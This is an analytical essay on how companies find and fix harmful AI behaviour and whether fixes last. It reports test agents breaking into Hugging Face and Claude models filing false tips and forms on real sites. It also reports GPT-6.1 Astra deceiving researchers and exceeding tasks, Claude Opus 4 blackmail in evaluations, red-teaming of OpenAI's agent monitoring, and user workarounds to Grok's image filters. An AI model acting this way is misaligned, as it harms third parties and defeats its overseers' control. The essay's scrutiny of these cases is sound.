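In one case, in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. About 700 agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on July 21 and reported on August 26 that it was restricting and monitoring its tests more closely, well before California sued.

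OpenAI also let two outside researchers, from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, test its repairs. They spent three weeks examining the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, training in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards, according to METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). In October OpenAI reported that it now monitored every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its leading model that September. The change closely matches the researchers' finding, so they probably deserve some of the credit.

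Anthropic also reviewed its own test records in July. On July 30, the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet. OpenAI's disclosure nine days earlier may have prompted the review, though the timing alone can't establish that. If it did, this would support the prediction that exposing one company leads its rivals to act.

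Anthropic's first search missed an incident. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), staff had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did in each test. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, they came across a set the agent had overlooked and found a fourth incident in it, from January. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic's staff did all the searching, but they found the fourth incident only because they were preparing records for an outside organization.

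The less serious cases took longer to surface. On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions on data, among other things. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

One of the sites was a Philadelphia police site where the public can send tips about unsolved murders. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached it on July 18 while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It wrote in a tip, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported.

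The police learned of the tip only on October 7, when Anthropic told them. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the police criticized the company for taking two months to report it. The call actually came 81 days after the tip. The order in which Anthropic searched probably explains part of the delay. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that staff looked first for incidents as serious as the earlier break-ins and only afterward for milder ones. Those priorities were sensible, but they left the police unaware of false information in their own records.

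By the time it published the report, Anthropic had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools would reliably catch such actions. It also said it was modifying Claude's training. According to Rijo, the new tools blocked every case in the report when Anthropic tried them. That is encouraging, but a test on known cases doesn't show whether the tools would catch new ones. Nobody outside the company has checked the result.

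It is unclear whether Anthropic's staff needed outside pressure to get internet access suspended during tests. The company found most of the cases in its own review, although the operator of a link-shortening service contacted it directly. Anthropic also briefed the White House before publishing. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026), a weaker source, reports that the White House responded by demanding that AI companies disclose such behavior immediately. That demand apparently came too late to prompt this disclosure but may speed up the next one. Suspending internet access makes tests less realistic but takes nothing away from paying customers, so the staff who wanted it probably met little resistance.

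| Case | Public date | Pressure | First action | Effective fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o | By April 27, 2025 | Testers' doubts before April 24; users' complaints by April 27 | April 27, 2025 | About April 29, 2025, by rollback |
| Copilot Designer's violent images | March 6, 2024, or earlier | Jones's internal reports, from late 2023; public letters, March 6, 2024 | By March 8, 2024 | Not established |
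| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 21, 2026 | Not clear before the first action; METR's tests later | By August 26, 2026 | Not established |
| Claude's actions on real websites | October 9, 2026 | Anthropic's own review, from July 2026 | By October 9, 2026 | Not established |

### A release that staff stopped

GPT-6.1 Astra never reached users. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarizes the *Wall Street Journal*.

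Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't count as fixing a deployed system, because nobody outside OpenAI had been using it. It was also easier than most fixes, since no customer had built software on the model. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two related models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. The main drawback was probably some lost time against its rivals.

The decision fits OpenAI's promise, 17 months earlier, to let bad behavior block a launch. The evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have been far more concrete than a feeling that something was off, so the decision doesn't show that testers' impressions are now enough to stop a release. California had also just opened its investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and a new model that acted beyond its instructions could have caused a similar incident. Staff may have won the argument partly because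 managers could easily foresee the bad publicity.

### The fixes nobody records

Most of what safety staff achieve probably never becomes public. For example, an engineer might notice that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines and change the training data so that the next version gives better advice. Incident databases don't include the case because no reporter writes about it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff at one company repair 90 faults before anyone outside notices them. Outsiders expose another ten, and the company repairs eight of those. Staff would then have made 90 of the 98 repairs, or 92%, without outside pressure. A researcher working from news reports would find only the other eight, and might wrongly conclude that staff never get anything fixed by themselves.

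Warnings that managers ignored would also be missing from news reports, unless one of the faults later caused a scandal. Staff's failed attempts to get faults fixed at Microsoft and xAI became known because Jones wrote letters and former employees talked to reporters. A lack of reports therefore doesn't show that the system is working.

System cards could reveal part of what is missing. Developers publish them with many new models, describing how they tested the model and what they found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, for example, includes a detailed assessment of misaligned behavior. Comparing the cards for successive models can show that a fault has disappeared, if the developer repeats the same test. But OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode mentions system cards only for "big new launches", which would exclude the kind of update that caused the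 problem.

Smaller changes might show up in release notes, although OpenAI admitted that its notes on the GPT-4o update contained too little information. System prompts are more precise. Anthropic and xAI publish at least some of their chatbots' prompts, and comparing two versions shows what the company changed and roughly when, but seldom why. Neither source covers changes to filters, which a company may want to keep secret so that people can't get around them.

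The most useful document would be a company's record of its own release decisions, including each objection staff raised, who overruled it and on what evidence. OpenAI's May 2 account is in effect a short version of this. Otherwise, outsiders see such records mainly through lawsuits. New Mexico's case against Meta, for example, made public the company's safety staff's objections to romantic chatbots for minors. Lawsuits mostly reveal cases that ended badly, because nobody sues over a launch that staff stopped. Evaluators such as METR, who see confidential material and publish some of what they find, could give a less one-sided picture.

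### When staff need help from outside

Staff seem to have the best chance of getting harmful behavior fixed before a release, when the behavior isn't yet bringing in revenue. Even then, they may need a test result that managers have agreed in advance to treat as decisive. The people who doubted the GPT-4o update had no such result, while its supporters could point to an A/B test in which users liked the model. If OpenAI had already been running a sycophancy test with a pass mark, those doubts might have stopped the update.

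The cost-of-delay model predicts that once a product is on the market, staff will need outside help to get harmful behavior fixed if that behavior attracts users. The cases at xAI and Meta support this. Grok's image editing was drawing people to the app, and Meta's chief executive wanted the chatbots to be as engaging as possible. At both companies, staff had warned about the problem months before an outcry led to restrictions. GPT-4o is a partial exception, because flattery can also keep people chatting, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It could do so without taking ChatGPT offline or losing the older version's users, and complaints were spreading quickly.

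Jones's case fits the model less well. The demons and mutilated bodies that Copilot Designer put into pictures probably attracted few users, and blocking a handful of phrases cost Microsoft almost nothing. Jones may have lacked a manager who was responsible for the problem and had a reason to deal with it that week. Publicity can give a manager that reason, even when little money is at stake, by making senior people ask what is going on.

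Staff can also create outside pressure themselves, as Jones did openly. Meta employees' worries led the *Wall Street Journal* to test the company's chatbots, and the *Washington Post* learned about the warnings at X and xAI from people who had worked there. Insiders and the press share credit for the fix in cases like these, because the insiders knew what was wrong but had no power to change it, and reporters could damage the company's reputation if it ignored them.

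Speaking out is risky for employees, and the law protects them only in some cases. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred large developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger. It probably wouldn't protect someone in Jones's position, because violent pictures from an image generator fall far short of the law's definition of catastrophic.

A serious objection is that all of this underrates safety staff. Outside pressure becomes visible mainly when they have already failed, so well-known incidents tend to leave out the problems they prevented. Safety staff write the rules a model learns from, decide which requests it should refuse and run the tests before each release. Outsiders can demand a repair, but people inside the companies had to build every change to Grok, ChatGPT and Copilot Designer. Anthropic's record supports this view. In pre-release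 evaluations in 2025, Claude Opus 4 resorted to misconduct such as blackmail in up to 96% of the scenarios in one simulated company, according to The Jerusalem Post. Anthropic has since reported fixing this in later models. No user is known to have suffered from the fault.

This argument is probably right if measured by the number of repairs. Finding and correcting faults is a large part of these teams' work, and most faults are cheap to fix and embarrass nobody. But nearly all the evidence comes from the companies, which choose what to publish. Rijo pointed out, for instance, that Anthropic's October report gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of test runs in which they occurred. A long list of cheap repairs would also be weak evidence of what happens when staff object to something that makes money.

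Companies could easily provide better evidence by publishing how many faults staff found before outsiders did, how long each fault took to repair, and how many warnings managers rejected. Waiting perhaps a year to publish would protect trade secrets and give attackers little to use.

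## Do the fixes work, and do they last?

Companies seldom publish what happened after a fix, so most of the evidence comes from outsiders who tried the product again. They have found that some fixes never worked, some covered only part of a product, and some were undone by a later change. A filter that never worked needs rebuilding, one that covers a single app needs extending, and a fault that comes back needs repeated checks.

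### Nine reporters test Grok

After X announced its wider restrictions on January 14, 2026, nine Reuters reporters in the US and UK gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. According to Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, the person in their made-up stories was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not agreed to the edit, and was sometimes shy or a survivor of abuse. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or sex acts.

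Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 image requests from Reuters reporters (82%) between January 14 and 16. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person in the picture was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the picture would be used to degrade the person. On January 27 and 28, Grok fulfilled 29 of 43 requests (67%). ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every identical or nearly identical prompt that Reuters gave them, so xAI could presumably have built a chatbot that refused too.

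Reuters could not tell whether the lower second rate reflected a change to Grok or chance. If nothing had changed, two samples of this size would still differ by at least that much about one time in ten. Also, not every unfulfilled request is evidence that a safeguard worked. Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases. In others it gave no answer, a generic error message or a picture of somebody else.

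The public @Grok account, meanwhile, was no longer producing a flood of such images. X's announcement was mainly about that account, so the fix arguably worked as announced, but xAI told the authorities that it had also fixed the rest of Grok. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), xAI said it had blocked sexualized deepfakes on the @Grok account on January 8 and on every other version of Grok on January 14. Tech Policy Press reported that xAI told a Dutch court it had stringent safeguards in place by January 20. Reuters ran its second round a week after that date. By xAI's claims, the fix in the private chatbot had failed, unless xAI did not count bikinis and humiliating poses as sexualized.

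If xAI's date of January 8 is right, it also explains why AI Forensics found far fewer such images on X before the company announced its restrictions.

Some of the protection may have depended on the gender of the person in the photo. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reported on a test by *The Verge* in which Grok still undressed men after the January changes.

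### From March to October

The Dutch case shows how much a company risks by claiming that its fix is complete. Offlimits, a nonprofit that combats online sexual abuse, sued xAI and X. Shortly before the March 12 hearing, it used Grok to make a video of a nude person, according to Al Jazeera's *Dutch court bans xAI’s Grok from generating nonconsensual nude images*. A single video is little evidence of how often a safeguard fails, but it was enough to cast doubt on xAI's claim that Grok could no longer do this. xAI also argued that it could not stop all abuse of its tools (Cyprus Mail, 2026), which is more believable but hard to reconcile with its first argument.

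On March 26 the court ordered the companies to stop generating and distributing such images. The penalty for disobeying is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. It would therefore stop growing after 100 days of violations.

By April, users had found ways around the restrictions on X. NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes* reported that Grok now seemed to refuse or ignore requests to put someone "in a bikini". But it would pose someone like a stick figure with its legs spread, swap clothes between two photos, or turn an ordinary photo into a sexualized video. These workarounds suggest that xAI was better at blocking familiar wording than at training Grok to recognize the harm.

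In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) found sexual deepfakes on Grok.com pages. The pages did not show when users had created the images, so some may have dated from before the restrictions. The pages became unavailable after the magazine contacted the companies. Similarly, app stores removed undressing apps after investigators named them.

The latest published test seems to be one *The Guardian* reported on October 1, 2026. In that test, according to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026), Grok and ChatGPT both refused to remove a dress from a picture of a woman, though Grok offered a "less explicit version" that might show her in underwear. Both removed her hijab. The woman was AI-generated, so the test doesn't show what Grok would do with a photo of a real person, and one request can't establish a failure rate.

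| Test, 2026 | What the tester examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, January 14–16 | 55 requests to the private chatbot | 45 fulfilled |
| Reuters, January 27–28 | 43 requests to the private chatbot | 29 fulfilled |
| Offlimits, by March 12 | An attempt to make a nude video | Succeeded |
| NBC News, April | A month of public posts on X | Dozens of sexualized images |
| WIRED, June | Hundreds of public links on Grok.com | Dozens of sexualized images or videos |
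| *The Guardian*, October | A request to remove a dress | Refused, with a milder offer |

Grok probably improved over the year, at least on X, but the table can't show by how much. Only the two Reuters rounds are at all comparable, and they were less than two weeks apart.

### Grok's instructions go wrong again and again

Grok's earlier system prompt problems are a better example of a fault that comes back. xAI fixed each one quickly, but another soon followed.

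| 2025 | What users saw | xAI's stated cause | xAI's stated safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | An instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | A change by an employee who had come from OpenAI | Keeping the prompt open to users |
| May | Remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated replies | An unauthorized change to the prompt | Publishing prompts, reviewing every change, monitoring around the clock |
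| July | Praise of Hitler | Outdated code that made Grok echo extremist posts for 16 hours | Removing the code and restructuring the system |

After the February incident, xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that the company had reverted the prompt as soon as people pointed it out, adding, "If you ask me, the system is working as it should" (Fortune, 2025). It worked in that users could read the prompt and complain, but nothing had stopped one employee from changing what Grok told the public.

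xAI promised such a check in May, and Grok was praising Hitler less than eight weeks later. Shortly before that, xAI had added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It deleted the line during the scandal, but later blamed the outdated code. Either the reviewers approved a change without foreseeing its effects, or the promised review did not cover the code that mattered.

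Within days xAI disclosed two more problems, this time with its new model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found a meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked what it thought, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI changed the prompt again, and Willison singled out a new line requiring Grok's answers to come from independent analysis.

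xAI repeatedly released changes without catching their effects, and fixing each bad prompt did not solve that problem. The resulting faults were different, although deferring to Musk's opinions resembled the February instruction to ignore his critics.

### Google Photos still can't find a gorilla

In June 2015, Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that Google Photos had labeled pictures of him and a friend "gorillas". Google apologized and soon removed the label. It also said it was working on longer-term fixes, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

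In January 2018, *Wired* tested the app by uploading tens of thousands of animal photos. The app could find pandas and poodles, but searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing. Google confirmed that it had blocked the words and said image labeling was still an early technology. The latest published check seems to be from May 2023, when a *New York Times* test showed that the app still could not find gorillas, and neither could Apple's photo app.

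This fix has lasted for years with little inconvenience to users, since few people need to search their photos for gorillas. But because the product never uses the label, nobody can test whether Google ever repaired the underlying fault. By 2023 Google had stopped blaming early technology and told the newspaper that the feature's benefit did not outweigh the risk of harm. That is probably correct from the company's point of view, because restoring the label would please almost no one and a single new mistake would cause a scandal. A temporary block can easily become permanent when it harms nobody who matters to the company.

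### Testing the protections for children

Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024. In 2025, the two child-safety groups whose findings Disney cited, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, tested the service using accounts registered to children. Over 50 hours with 50 chatbots, adult researchers counted 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. The separate model had clearly not made the service safe, although an ordinary teenager would probably have had fewer harmful interactions, because the researchers chose the characters and steered the conversations.

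Character.AI made a much broader fix when it ended open-ended chat for minors, a change it announced in October 2025 and completed that November. Whether this works depends mostly on whether the company can tell which users are minors. There seems to be no published test of its ability to do so with a comparable sample.

The CCDH, the nonprofit that later counted Grok's images, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5, with the same 120 prompts on subjects such as suicide and eating disorders. It judged 52 of GPT-4o's answers harmful (43%) and 63 of GPT-5's (53%). The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the results provide no evidence that the newer model was safer. OpenAI replied that the CCDH had used the API instead of ChatGPT and had missed improvements made in early October 2025. The first point is fair, since testing through the API leaves out protections that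 exist only in the app.

Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, got around one such protection, OpenAI's parental controls, in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account. One attempt is enough to show that the controls can be bypassed, but not how many teenagers bypass them.

In November and December 2025, CNN and the CCDH tested ten chatbots while posing as 13-year-old boys planning violent attacks. They collected 720 answers and found that Meta AI assisted in 97% of its answers and ChatGPT in 61%. Meta's August changes were about flirting and self-harm, so these results don't show that those changes failed. They do suggest that protecting teenagers from one kind of harmful conversation does little to protect them from another. Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problem, a claim that outsiders would again have to check.

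### Do fixes last longer when someone is checking?

Fixes that companies only announced have a poor record. xAI's promised review of prompts did not prevent the July incident, and Facebook promised to block discriminatory housing advertisements but failed a retest within the year. Some fixes with outside checks did better. Facebook's court-supervised advertising system was still reducing the gaps in 2025, and the companies named in the facial-analysis audit had improved when researchers tested them again. But cars updated in Tesla's Autopilot recall kept crashing, even though US regulators were monitoring the recall.

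These few cases can't settle the question, partly because the selection is biased in both directions. A regulator who keeps checking will find failures that would go unnoticed elsewhere, which makes supervised fixes look worse. Reporters tend to return to companies they already distrust, so announced fixes look worse too. Hardly any of the fixes have a published retest from more than a year later. I wouldn't base a rule on my best guess, but the cases fit the modest view that checking helps most when it goes on for years and measures the harm against a fixed target.

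Canada's investigation of Grok shows what a company may offer when nobody has set such a target. X told the Privacy Commissioner that its early measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner objected that X had not given the original total and that xAI had supplied no figures for the standalone app and website. In June 2026 the commissioner concluded that the companies had not shown that their safeguards worked, and recommended suspending Grok's image generator until they could. The companies refused, but promised quarterly reports with statistics and a yearly audit by an outside firm. If the commissioner publishes the results, they could become the best evidence on whether Grok's fix lasts.

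Companies may also be held legally liable for announcing fixes that don't work. On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued X and other Musk companies over sexualized images made with Grok. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports Virginia's allegation that X's January statements about its restrictions were misleading, in part because people could still make the images through Grok's standalone app and website. Grok's developer, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it acted promptly to tighten protections. If the states win, companies will have a reason to test fixes before announcing them, or to announce less.

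The EU's ban on undressing tools could also lead to more checking if it is enforced. Two days after the ban took effect, Bos (2026) reported in *Uitkleedapps verboden in de EU, maar handhaving hapert* that enforcement was faltering.

### What a fair retest requires

A fair retest starts with the prompts that revealed the harm. Otherwise, a different result may only reflect different prompts. The tester should then add reworded versions that the company has not seen. If the original prompts no longer produce the harm but the reworded ones do, the company has probably blocked those specific prompts without fixing the underlying fault.

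The tester also has to cover every version of the product. For Grok, that means the public account, the chatbot inside X, the app and the website, with free and paid accounts and in more than one country. Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) is a useful step because it tests the consumer apps of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, not just the models underneath. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) report in the accompanying policy memo that roughly one in three attacks on these chatbots ended with harmful content. Repeating the same attacks next year would show whether that rate has changed.

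Asking a chatbot about its own safeguards is not a reliable way to find out whether they work. Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that on January 20, Grok told a Euronews reporter it could not reliably generate half-naked images of real people. A week later, it generated images of Reuters reporters in bikinis.

Repeated runs matter because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. If it still fails one time in twenty, a tester who tries ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no failure. The tester would need 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Comparing two rates takes more tries. If the true rate fell from 82% to 67%, Reuters would have needed about 140 requests in each round to have a good chance of showing that the drop wasn't luck.

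Finally, somebody has to repeat the tests, ideally after each major new model, because a new model can bring back a fault that the company had fixed in the old one. Regulators are better placed to do this than newspapers, which need a fresh story each time. Ofcom planned to begin regular tests of social media in the summer of 2026, using accounts for fictional children aged 13 to 17, and is also researching AI chatbots, according to its *Transparency notice* (2026). Publishing the failure rates each time, even when they are low, would let parents and other regulators see which protections still work.
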